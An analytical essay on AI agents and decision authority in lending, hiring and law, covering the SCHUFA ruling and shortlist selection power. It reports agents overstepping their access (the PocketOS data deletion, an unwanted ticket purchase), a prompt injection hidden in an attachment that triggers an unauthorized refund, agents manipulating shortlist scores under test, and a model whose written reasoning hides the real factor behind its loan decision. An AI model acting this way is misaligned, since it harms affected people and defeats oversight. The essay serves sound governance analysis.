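# How AI agents come to hold decision authority, and what should be settled first: accountable parties, limits, reversibility and correction

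## Capability, access and authority: the basic distinctions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools, for instance by searching a database, sending a letter or moving money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 loan applications a month. The agent refuses 4,000 of them, and 200 of those refusals (5%) are wrong because the applicants met the bank's own lending criteria.

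Testing can show whether an agent is capable of judging a loan application. It cannot show whether the agent may turn one down, because that depends on decision authority, the recognised right to settle a matter for an organisation or a person. The agent has that authority only if someone who holds the right to lend has passed it on. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes capability as a property of the system and permission as dependent on the setting. For example, being able to give out medication does not in itself give a machine the right to do so in a clinic.

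Accuracy does not give an agent authority either. The lending agent gets 3,800 of its 4,000 refusals correct. If human loan officers do worse, that is a decent argument for letting the agent decide, but somebody at the bank still has to accept or reject that argument. According to *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, imagines a user who asks an AI assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer, the company running the system, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The paper therefore proposes that at least one person or organisation be accountable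 for every uncompensated direct harm.

### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of agents tend to confuse four things, each of which can be present without the others. Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not it is allowed to. Autonomy is how much it does without a person stepping in. Access is what its credentials and tools technically let it reach or change. Decision authority is the right already described.

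If the lending agent were disconnected from the bank's loan system, it would be just as capable of judging applications but unable to refuse any. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that ExxonMobil deliberately built for its oil and gas engineers, who have some 20,000 field reports a year to get through. The system queries databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. The company rates it as able to carry out multi-step tasks under supervision but limits it to advice, and engineers take every action that affects a physical or production system. The limit exists mainly because nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent source of truth, and because wrongly sized equipment cannot be removed once it is down the well.

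Access without authority usually comes to light through an accident. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental companies, took nine seconds to delete much of the firm's data from the previous three months. It had found a stored access token, a credential that lets a program issue commands. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder, Crane, explains that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it also allowed deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, reports that PocketOS has its data back and that the agent's request got the same response as one from a routine deployment script. The system confirmed that the token was valid but did not check whether anyone had authorized the agent to delete a database.

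The cause of a second case is disputed. In December 2025 an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, based on accounts from Amazon employees, that the company's coding agent Kiro caused it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, and says any tool or person could have made the same error. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Even on Amazon's account, an engineer was working with broader permissions than expected. Amazon adds that, by default, Kiro asks before acting. This default limits Kiro's autonomy but not what it can access once someone approves an action.

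An agent can also be given access deliberately and still have no right to use it in certain ways. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker but whose permissions forbid it to place one. Telling the lending agent in its instructions that it is "a junior credit analyst" may steer its behaviour, but nothing outside the model will enforce that job title as a limit.

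A system can also have authority without capability, and this arrangement is much older. Many lenders refuse applicants whose score falls below a fixed line. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on data from the credit-scoring company FICO in which a routine update to the scoring model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to carry it across the policy threshold. The threshold rule only compares two numbers. It has no goal, tools or intelligence, yet it settles whether the applicant gets the loan because the lender has adopted a policy of following it. The right to lend still belongs to the lender, which exercises it through the rule.

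The remaining term is autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an "autonomous monitor" for public offices that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs almost entirely by itself but cannot alter official records. By contrast, the paper's "supertool" can update records or send formal notices, but does nothing until a human operator triggers each step.

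### From output to effect

"The AI refused my loan" describes several events as if they were one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) bases much of its analysis on distinguishing a model's output from a decision, and a decision from an action. In its account, text or a number from a model becomes a decision only when a person or an agent's planning component adopts it. The decision becomes an action only when a tool runs with credentials that can change the outside world.

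The table shows one application at each stage of the chain. The last column adapts the book's scheme of responsibilities, which combines the action and its effect into one stage.

| Step | In the lending case | What changes | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The model estimates an 11% chance of default | The bank has an estimate, and is committed to nothing | The model's owner and the bank, for accuracy and fairness |
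| Recommendation | The agent proposes refusal | A view of how much risk is too much has entered | Whoever runs the planning step and whoever set its objective, for the grounds |
| Decision | A loan officer, or the agent itself, adopts the proposal | The bank has a position on this applicant | Whoever adopted it and whoever delegated that power, for using judgement rather than reflex |
| Action | The agent writes the refusal to the file and sends the letter | The refusal exists outside the system | The bank, for whether the agent had permission and whether the step can be undone |
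| Effect | The applicant goes without the loan and perhaps loses a flat | Someone's circumstances are different | The bank, for what the refusal does to the applicant |

The paper calls for the record of each case to cover the effect of the action as well as the action itself: what changed, for whom, and whether anyone has reversed it. It also points out that effects become data for later decisions. A recorded refusal, for example, may feed into the next assessment of the same person. This completes what we can call a decision loop, the repeated cycle in which information leads to a choice, the choice to an action, and the result to the next choice.

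Separating the steps helps locate a fault. The bank's 200 wrong refusals could come from a stale credit record (a bad output), an over-cautious reading of the lending policy (a bad recommendation), or an officer who clicks through the queue without checking the cases (a bad decision). A letter sent to the wrong applicant would be a bad action after a good decision. An error rate of 5% does not show which step needs repair.

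The book gives an example of what happens when the steps run together. A state revenue department handles citizens' complaints with three agents in a row: one reads the complaint, one looks up the file and drafts a response, and one updates the record and can pay refunds. A citizen's scanned attachment contains a line that people can't see but the model can read, stating that the matter is settled and that the office should refund 5,000 rupees. The first agent faithfully summarises the attachment. The second treats the summary as part of the file, drafts a closure and requests the refund. No component has malfunctioned, but the third agent is about to pay a refund that no human decided to pay.

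Darapaneni and colleagues present their vocabulary as their own, not as an established standard. Defining output, decision and action as separate steps also does not keep them separate in practice, because software can run through all three in a fraction of a second, inside a single program. The steps are separate only where the organisation has put something between them that can stop the next one, such as a check or a person.

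### One model in four settings

Han distinguishes four ways a financial firm can use the same agent: to assist, to recommend, to act with approval, and to act autonomously. In lending, an agent that assists retrieves an applicant's data, and one that recommends proposes terms. An agent that acts with approval issues terms that someone has approved, while an autonomous one approves, denies or prices the loan itself.

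In the first setting, the lending agent prepares 10,000 file summaries a month, and loan officers read them and decide. A misleading summary can still cause a wrong refusal, but the officer has made the decision and can give reasons for it, so the bank mainly needs to know what the summary contained. In the second setting, the agent proposes refusal 4,000 times, 200 of them wrongly. The bank has to keep each proposal with its grounds, because an officer may have followed it and a later reviewer will want to know why.

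In the third setting, the agent issues terms and sends refusals as soon as a person signs off. With 10,000 applications, that means about 500 sign-offs each working day. The record has to show what the approver saw, what the approval covered and what the agent then did. In the fourth setting, nobody signs off, and all 200 wrong letters go out unless the bank catches them another way. The bank must be able to account for any of the 4,000 refusals months later from its records alone, since there is no officer to ask.

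Nothing about the model has changed along the way. It is as capable in the first setting as in the fourth, and 5% of the refusals it favours are wrong in both. What has grown is the burden of evidence. Han expresses this as a "verifiability gap":

$$G = \max(0,\ \rho(A) - V)$$

Here *A* is the authority the agent exercises in a particular decision, *ρ(A)* is the amount of verification required for that authority under an auditor's standard, and *V* is the verification that the firm's retained records can support. Verification involves both explaining why the decision came out as it did and reconstructing the process that produced it. Moving the agent from recommending to acting raises *ρ(A)* but does not change *V*. A bank can therefore cause the required verification to exceed what its records support by changing one setting, without changing the model.

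*V* can also fall without any change by the firm. Han ran 32 constructed financial cases through four successive releases of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model, over 185 days, using the same instructions throughout. The most common verdict in each case was the same for the first two releases. Agreement with the original verdicts then fell to about 91%, and every changed verdict was more cautious. Three changed cases out of 32 are too few to estimate how often this will happen to a bank, but they show that a firm that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to reproduce its earlier refusals, even if it has changed nothing itself.

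Han concludes from this that an agent's authority should level off below its capability, at the point where the firm runs out of evidence, and calls this limit an "authority ceiling". This is sensible advice, but it is untested as a prediction of how firms behave, because the experiments measure whether decisions can be reproduced, not how banks hand out authority. By design, the gap also doesn't measure whether a decision was correct or fair, so a bank with complete records could have a gap of zero on every one of its 200 wrong refusals.

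### Why levels of autonomy do not settle the question

Han's four settings resemble popular scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the highest, the agent plans and acts while the user watches and can trigger an emergency stop. The paper treats the level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every step, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple task.

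This scale usefully describes how people and agents work together, but it does not establish who is entitled to decide. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If an intake agent at the bank passes applications to the lending agent, the intake agent is the user and could fill the "approver" role. The system would then be classed at the approver level with no person approving anything. Even when the approver is human, the level does not show whether that person may commit the bank's money. The scale also omits the applicant, who neither uses the agent nor requests anything of it.

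The ExxonMobil framework is the best reason to doubt that levels and authority are separate matters. Zheng and colleagues score what a system can do and, separately, the autonomy the company allows it. The organisation grants the allowed level, and the top level expressly includes the authority to make decisions, with the organisation remaining accountable. A level can therefore convey authority, but it applies to all of an agent's decisions at once. The lending agent might reasonably be allowed to approve small loans by itself and to ask applicants freely for missing payslips, but not to refuse anyone, and no single level describes that combination. *Agentic Artifact Creation* recommends attaching permission to particular decisions and actions instead of to one general setting for human involvement, which fits the bank's problem better. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply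 chains, likewise warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy.

Letting capability cap the level, as the ExxonMobil scheme does, creates another difficulty. The scheme's simplest systems, such as pattern-recognition models, get the lowest allowed level, where a person starts each task and stays in full control. A credit threshold is even simpler, yet it may decide thousands of applications without anyone looking at them. A review that starts with how advanced the system is could easily overlook it.

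Two banks could run identical agents in the fourth setting. At one, the board has voted to give the agent written permission to refuse loans within limits. At the other, someone in operations switched on automatic processing to clear a backlog and never switched it off. Both agents have the same autonomy, but only the first has decision authority. The second agent's 4,000 refusals still reach applicants, so it has what economists call real or effective authority, meaning actual control over the outcome, regardless of who formally decides.

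## When a score or recommendation becomes the decision

An agent can gain effective authority because someone forgot to switch off automatic processing, but it can also do so at a bank where a loan officer signs every refusal. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), explain how by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally outrank a company's board but have limited control over it. The top executives may dominate the board, and often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

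Information moves control down the hierarchy. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

### Why the signature follows the recommendation

In the model, a principal hires a subordinate to look into at least three projects that seem identical at first. Each project would bring her some profit and him some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. At least one project is bad enough for the principal, and at least one for the subordinate, that neither would choose blindly. When they investigate, the principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort.

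If the principal learns the facts, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite. That is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far their interests coincide. She accepts, because rejecting the proposal would leave her with nothing and picking another project could be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

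$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where *g<sub>P</sub>(E)* is the cost of her own investigation. In the middle term she knows nothing, he knows everything, and she approves. The subordinate has real authority with probability *(1 − E)e*, although the formal right to decide never leaves her.

The principal will investigate up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it gains:

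$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$$

The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more closely aligned with the principal, so a principal with a good adviser has sound reasons to check less. She also checks less when each check is more burdensome, for instance because she has too many decisions to make.

Suppose five officers share the bank's 500 or so daily sign-offs, so each has about 100 files in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, an officer can read only 16 of them. If the agent has a proposal ready for every file, it has effective authority over the other 84. Over a month, officers sign about 10,000 applications, and the agent has effective authority over about 8,400 of them.

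Parts of the model do not fit software well. In the model, close supervision discourages the subordinate from investigating, which gives the principal a reason to supervise less. A lending agent does not work less carefully because an officer will read the file. It also has no career to advance, so *α* has to represent how well its objective matches the bank's. The equations do not include the applicant's interests.

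Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An uninformed principal who fears one particular kind of project can still refuse to sign until the subordinate produces hard evidence that rules it out. A credit score alone gives a loan officer no such evidence to check.

### The SCHUFA judgment

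The leading legal case on this problem began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness and holds data on more than 68 million of them. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and delete the entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

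OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled on 7 December 2023, in a judgment reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024). It turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the argument runs as follows:

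1. Article 22 covers a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble extends the word to "a measure" with such effects. The term is therefore broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
3. SCHUFA calculates its scores automatically.
4. Lenders draw strongly on them. When the score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.
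5. The score by itself therefore affects the applicant significantly.
6. Calculating it is already an automated decision, and SCHUFA is the one making it.

The court also relied on the purpose of the law. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. Asking the bank would not help her either, because the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. The court wanted to close this gap, which would have let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

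Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide.

Noguera points out that a bank employee had made the final decision. Until the ruling, companies had generally assumed that such a human step kept them outside Article 22. The court held that the relevant decision came earlier, at the point where no human was involved.

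The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the Court of Justice took from the Wiesbaden court without investigating it. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call the premise questionable because, in their experience, the agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too. But a contract records only what a lender has promised to do, and a lender with hundreds of files a day has a strong incentive to promise to consider other factors and then simply follow the score.

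A second difficulty is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how someone else uses it. Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion, but not when another weighs it among several. A credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes close to this in practice, since it requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how they are later used.

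### Enforcement and reform since the ruling

In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. According to datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, a consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process, found no human involved, and concluded that KSV1870's score had been the deciding factor.

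The authority then reached different conclusions about the two companies. KSV1870, which had only sent a score, had made an automated decision without any of the permitted grounds, because it had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no consent. The supplier, which turned the consumer away, had also made an automated decision, but the authority accepted it as necessary for entering into a contract and reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little. The order only forbids KSV1870 to calculate scores for automated decisions from this one complainant's data unless the complainant consents.

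The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 for failing to explain why it had turned down credit card applications. datenschutz notizen presents this as another application of the SCHUFA principles, but it is weaker evidence of the ruling's reach than the Austrian case, which depended on the ruling's new reading of Article 22. The Hamburg company had rejected applicants with no person involved, which Article 22 covered on any reading.

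SCHUFA changed its scoring on 17 March 2026. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, reports that the new score uses 12 published criteria instead of about 250, including payment failures, the age of the oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries. The score runs from 0 to 999, and consumers can look it up in a free account and recalculate it themselves. SCHUFA describes the reform as voluntary, but other commentators think the court's rulings had left it little choice.

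This addresses the secrecy OQ encountered. An officer or an applicant can now check the arithmetic, which in the economists' terms makes a soft number harder. It does not make lenders rely less on the result. One score also replaces six separate ones for different industries, so a mistake in the record now produces the same wrong number for a bank and a phone company. By March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

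### How other laws draw the line

The EU court looked at how much the score weighs. Lawmakers in Britain and California look at what the person does.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful. It also makes the answer less important, because it permits most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

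California's privacy regulator wrote a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Much of the customer data that banks hold is exempt from the underlying statute, so only the definition is relevant to the lending example.

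A bank officer can understand the score, read each file, and have the authority to approve anyone, and still refuse nearly every applicant with a low score.

| Test | What makes a decision automated | How the officer's refusals come out |
|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | Someone draws strongly on an automatically produced score | The scoring may itself be the decision, whatever the officer does afterwards |
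| UK | No meaningful human involvement | Probably not automated, though heavy reliance on profiling counts against the bank |
| California | No human who understands the output, analyses the case and can change the result | Not automated |

If the officer instead signed 100 files a day after reading 16, the result under the California test would be different for the other 84. The officer's authority to change a decision does not help the bank's argument unless the officer has analysed the case.

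The EU row is less certain than it looks, because the lending agent belongs to the bank. OQ's case involved three parties, and the gap in protection arose because one company produced the score and another used it. A bank that scores its own applicants can explain the score, so the court's second argument no longer applies, leaving only its argument about the score's effect. Boardman and Lölfing think cases without this gap could be treated differently.

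Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, removed this change in an early text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal, and the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the compromise text of April, confirms that the prohibition stays. The compromise also clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

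That would help a bank that automatically refuses its own applicants, but it would do little for an agency like KSV1870, which has no contract with the people it scores. It also leaves open what counts as a decision.

None of this is law. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies, as interpreted in SCHUFA.

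### Withholding the score

All of these tests depend on whether the score affected the decision, which is hard to see from outside. A bank can find out by experiment. Suppose it randomly divides 200 low-scoring applicants into two groups of 100. Officers who see the scores refuse 98 applicants in the first group. Comparable officers, who get the same kind of file without the score, refuse 60 in the second.

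$$98 - 60 = 38$$

If the two groups are alike, showing the score changed between 38 and 42 outcomes in 100. The net effect was 38 fewer approvals, but the score may also have persuaded officers to approve applicants they would otherwise have refused. There can be at most two such cases, because only two applicants in the first group got a loan. If there were two, 40 others must have gone from approval to refusal. Chance adds more uncertainty than this, because with only 100 applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way.

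The bank's ordinary records would show only that officers followed a low score 98% of the time. The records would look the same if officers without the score had also refused 98%. In that case the score would have had little or no effect, since officers and software would both have been reacting to the same missed payments. An officer who obeys the score will agree with it often, but so will one who reads the file and judges it correctly.

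The finding in OQ's case has the same weakness. Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, but this does not show what they would have done without the score. An experiment is useful for lenders who say that their staff consider the whole file, but unnecessary for the lenders Genicot mentions who refuse anyone below a fixed threshold.

If the bank runs the experiment on real applicants, some people in the second group will get loans they cannot repay. The bank can avoid this by not carrying out the second group of officers' decisions, though people may take less care over decisions that have no consequences. Officers who have worked with the score for years may also have learned to guess it from the file. Their blind decisions would then resemble the score, and the experiment would understate the score's influence.

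The experiment measures who or what determines the outcome, not how good the outcome is, so a difference of 38 does not mean 38 mistakes. Because the lending agent is right about 95% of its refusals, the officers who saw the score may well have made better decisions than those who did not.

### Good advisers and effective deciders

A critic can reply that this standard is too broad because it makes every good adviser a decider, since advice that never changed an outcome would be worthless. If a hospital withheld radiologists' reports from its surgeons, many operations would go differently, yet nobody thinks the radiologist decides whether to operate.

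The objection succeeds against any definition that rests on influence alone, but not against Aghion and Tirole's. In their model, an informed principal keeps real authority even when she agrees with the proposal, because she would have rejected one she disliked. The surgeon can look at the scan, question the radiologist and order another test, but an officer who has only a number and five minutes to review it has no grounds for disagreeing and in practice can only sign.

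To check which of these its officers resemble, the bank can run a second trial that attaches low scores to some files whose applicants plainly meet the lending criteria. Officers who treat the score as advice will approve most of them. If they refuse nearly all, the score has effective authority, regardless of their job description. Withholding the score could not have distinguished the two cases, because good advice and blind obedience can both produce a difference of 38.

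Some human advisers will also fail this second trial. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who take no interest until the finished thesis arrives, and who then usually have to accept it because they lack time. Such a jury seems to have lost control of the decision, so the critic's conclusion is true of some advisers, and in those cases it is not absurd.

It is harder to say how much influence a score must have before a decision "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice did not have to set a threshold, because the finding before it was that refusal was almost automatic. A score that changed 38 outcomes in 100 would plausibly qualify, but one that changed five probably would not, even though those five applicants would have lost their loans because of it.

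Identifying who effectively makes a decision also does not transfer the right to make it. The judgment gave SCHUFA duties towards the people it scores, but left the power to lend with the banks. In the Austrian case, the authority found that both companies had made an automated decision about the same consumer, and held each accountable for its own decision.

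## Rankings, shortlists and explanations: influence before the choice

A loan officer who questions every score and rejects bad advice may still have little control over the outcome, because the agent has chosen what the officer sees. Suppose the bank has twelve repayment plans for approved loans, and the plans differ in length, monthly amount and fees. The lending agent picks three for each borrower, ranks them and writes a sentence or two in favour of each. The officer then chooses one of the three.

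Suppose also that in 10% of cases the best plan for the borrower is not among the three. Even an officer who never makes a mistake will then fail to choose the best plan at least 10% of the time:

$$P(\text{officer chooses the best plan}) \le P(\text{best plan is shown}) = 0.9$$

Real officers sometimes miss the best plan even when it is on the screen. If it appears in 90% of cases and an officer recognises it nine times out of ten when it does, the officer will choose it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Training and extra time could recover nine of the missing 19 percentage points, but not the other ten, because in those cases the officer never sees the best plan.

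How much an omission matters depends on which plan the agent left out. The bank can ignore a missing plan that would have saved the borrower €5, but leaving out the only plan the borrower could afford may lead to a default. It also matters who defines "best". An agent that maximises the bank's interest income could leave out the cheapest plan every time, and by that measure the omission would not count as an error.

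An officer may reject the agent's top-ranked option in every case and still choose only from the agent's list. Asking whether the officer "draws strongly" on a score does not reveal this influence.

### Selection as a separate power

*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, gives a formal account of this influence. *Y* is the set of all options that legal, operational and ethical constraints permit, and *S* ⊆ *Y* is the set the agent presents. In the example, *Y* contains twelve plans and *S* contains three. An agent has selection power if it alone controls the step from *Y* to *S*. It can drop permitted options, make some more likely to appear by scoring them higher, or slant the reasons that accompany them.

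Compliance checks usually miss this because they examine only what is in *S*. All three plans may obey every lending rule and come with complete logs and explanations, even though a fourth plan that the bank would have preferred never appears. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment".

They also replace the single level of autonomy with separate amounts for thinking, selecting and acting:

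$$\sigma = (\sigma_{\text{cognition}},\ \sigma_{\text{selection}},\ \sigma_{\text{action}})$$

The bank could let the agent analyse borrowers freely, restrict its control over the list, and give it no power to issue a plan. This is more informative than a scale on which an agent that "only recommends" looks harmless. But the paper gives no unit for the three amounts, so they help describe an agent but can't be used to measure it.

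The proposed system takes selection away from the agent. A fixed program draws up a deliberately long list of candidates. The agent scores each one and writes arguments for and against it. Another fixed program removes candidates that break hard rules, score too low, or are beaten by another candidate on every criterion. It then divides the places on the shortlist among categories and fills them by a weighted lottery. A final step blocks options that lack a counterargument or a required disclosure, and shuffles the order. The system fixes the lottery's random numbers before the agent scores anything but reveals them only afterwards, so the agent cannot adapt its scores to the draw.

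De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this on 15 simulated tasks in fraud detection, payment monitoring and quarterly business reviews, with options drawn from a small, fixed pool of financial AI agents. They tried five attacks on the full system and on twelve altered versions, and counted an attack as successful if it biased the presented options without triggering a block.

With every safeguard on, 45% of attacks succeeded. Removing the rule that spreads options across categories raised this to 57%, while removing any other single safeguard changed it by at most four percentage points. Across all versions, inflating a favoured candidate's scores worked 83% of the time, setting every score just above the cutoff worked 75% of the time, slanting the reasons worked 30% of the time, and manipulating the order never worked.

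The paper concludes that the system prevents an agent from guaranteeing its favourite a place. Its own measure of concentration makes this less reassuring:

$$\text{SRI} = \max_y \left( P(y \in S) - \frac{1}{|S|} \right)$$

This "selection risk index" is the probability that the most frequently shortlisted option appears, minus a baseline. It averaged 0.81 with all safeguards on. Since the baseline is always above zero, the most favoured option appeared in more than 81% of shortlists on average. The index does not separate merit from manipulation, so that option may have deserved its place. The estimate is also rough because there were few runs per setting.

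The baseline is also questionable. If the bank showed three of its twelve plans at random, each would appear 25% of the time, but the formula subtracts a third. A plan could therefore appear noticeably more often than it would by chance and still have an index of zero.

The biggest gap is that De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not test an attack that excludes options. They left it out because the agent does not draw up the list, but the agent does score the list, and the system drops any candidate that scores below 0.3 on any measure. An agent could therefore hide a plan by scoring it 0.2 on one measure, and none of the five attacks was designed to exclude a rival this way. No people took part in the tests, so the results cannot show whether balanced reasons or a shuffled order would help an officer choose better.

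### How biased recommendations affect reviewers

AI screening can exclude job applicants for a reason nobody intended. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote, even when the content is of equal quality. This self-preference bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. A recruiter might therefore never see an applicant who writes without AI.

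A shortlist made with AI can also be better than the one it replaces. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews had a pass rate in the final interview about 20 percentage points higher than finalists chosen from résumés. The pass rate covers only people on the shortlist, so it doesn't show whether good candidates were left off.

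Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch such problems. In a survey cited by Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well such a review works in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and one was clearly unqualified. Participants who passed over the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group in each round.

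Without AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI advice recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the advice had a milder bias, modelled on real systems, and favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor often shifted their choices towards it.

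The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and could use it as an easy way to break the tie. The 90% figure would probably be lower if one candidate were plainly better. But many real shortlists contain near-ties, and a bias that settles all of them in the same direction can exclude a lot of people.

Professionals with money at stake were much less compliant. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of twelve pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. One AI system used gender and nationality in its grades and favoured men and Germans, while another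 ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice did change the overall result. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men. With the system that ignored gender, the gender preference disappeared but bias by nationality remained.

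A bank therefore cannot assume that officers who often disagree with the agent are filtering out its bias. An officer may reject many recommendations and still accept slightly more of those that favour one group. Telling officers to resist the agent would also have a drawback, since most participants in this experiment would have earned more by following either system completely.

### Three jobs of an explanation

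The reasons an agent gives can influence a choice, just as its list can, and people expect those reasons to serve three different purposes. A reviewer wants help checking whether the recommendation is right. The affected person wants grounds to object, whether or not the law gives them a right to an explanation. An investigator wants a record of what actually produced the output.

Suppose the agent explains a refusal to the officer by writing, "Debt payments take 45% of income, which is too high." The officer has the payslips and the credit file, and can use them to check the figure in two minutes. The explanation is much less useful to the applicant. The total may include a loan the applicant repaid last year, but the applicant can't spot the mistake because the explanation doesn't list the debts.

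It may also be an inaccurate record of the decision, because the ratio may not have been the deciding factor. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from 2025 act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. They created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as gender or religion, and looked for decisions that changed. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning cited that attribute.

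In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one answer and found that good credit outweighed it in the other. Neither answer cited religion as a factor, and an officer who recalculated the ratio would have found it correct in both. Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

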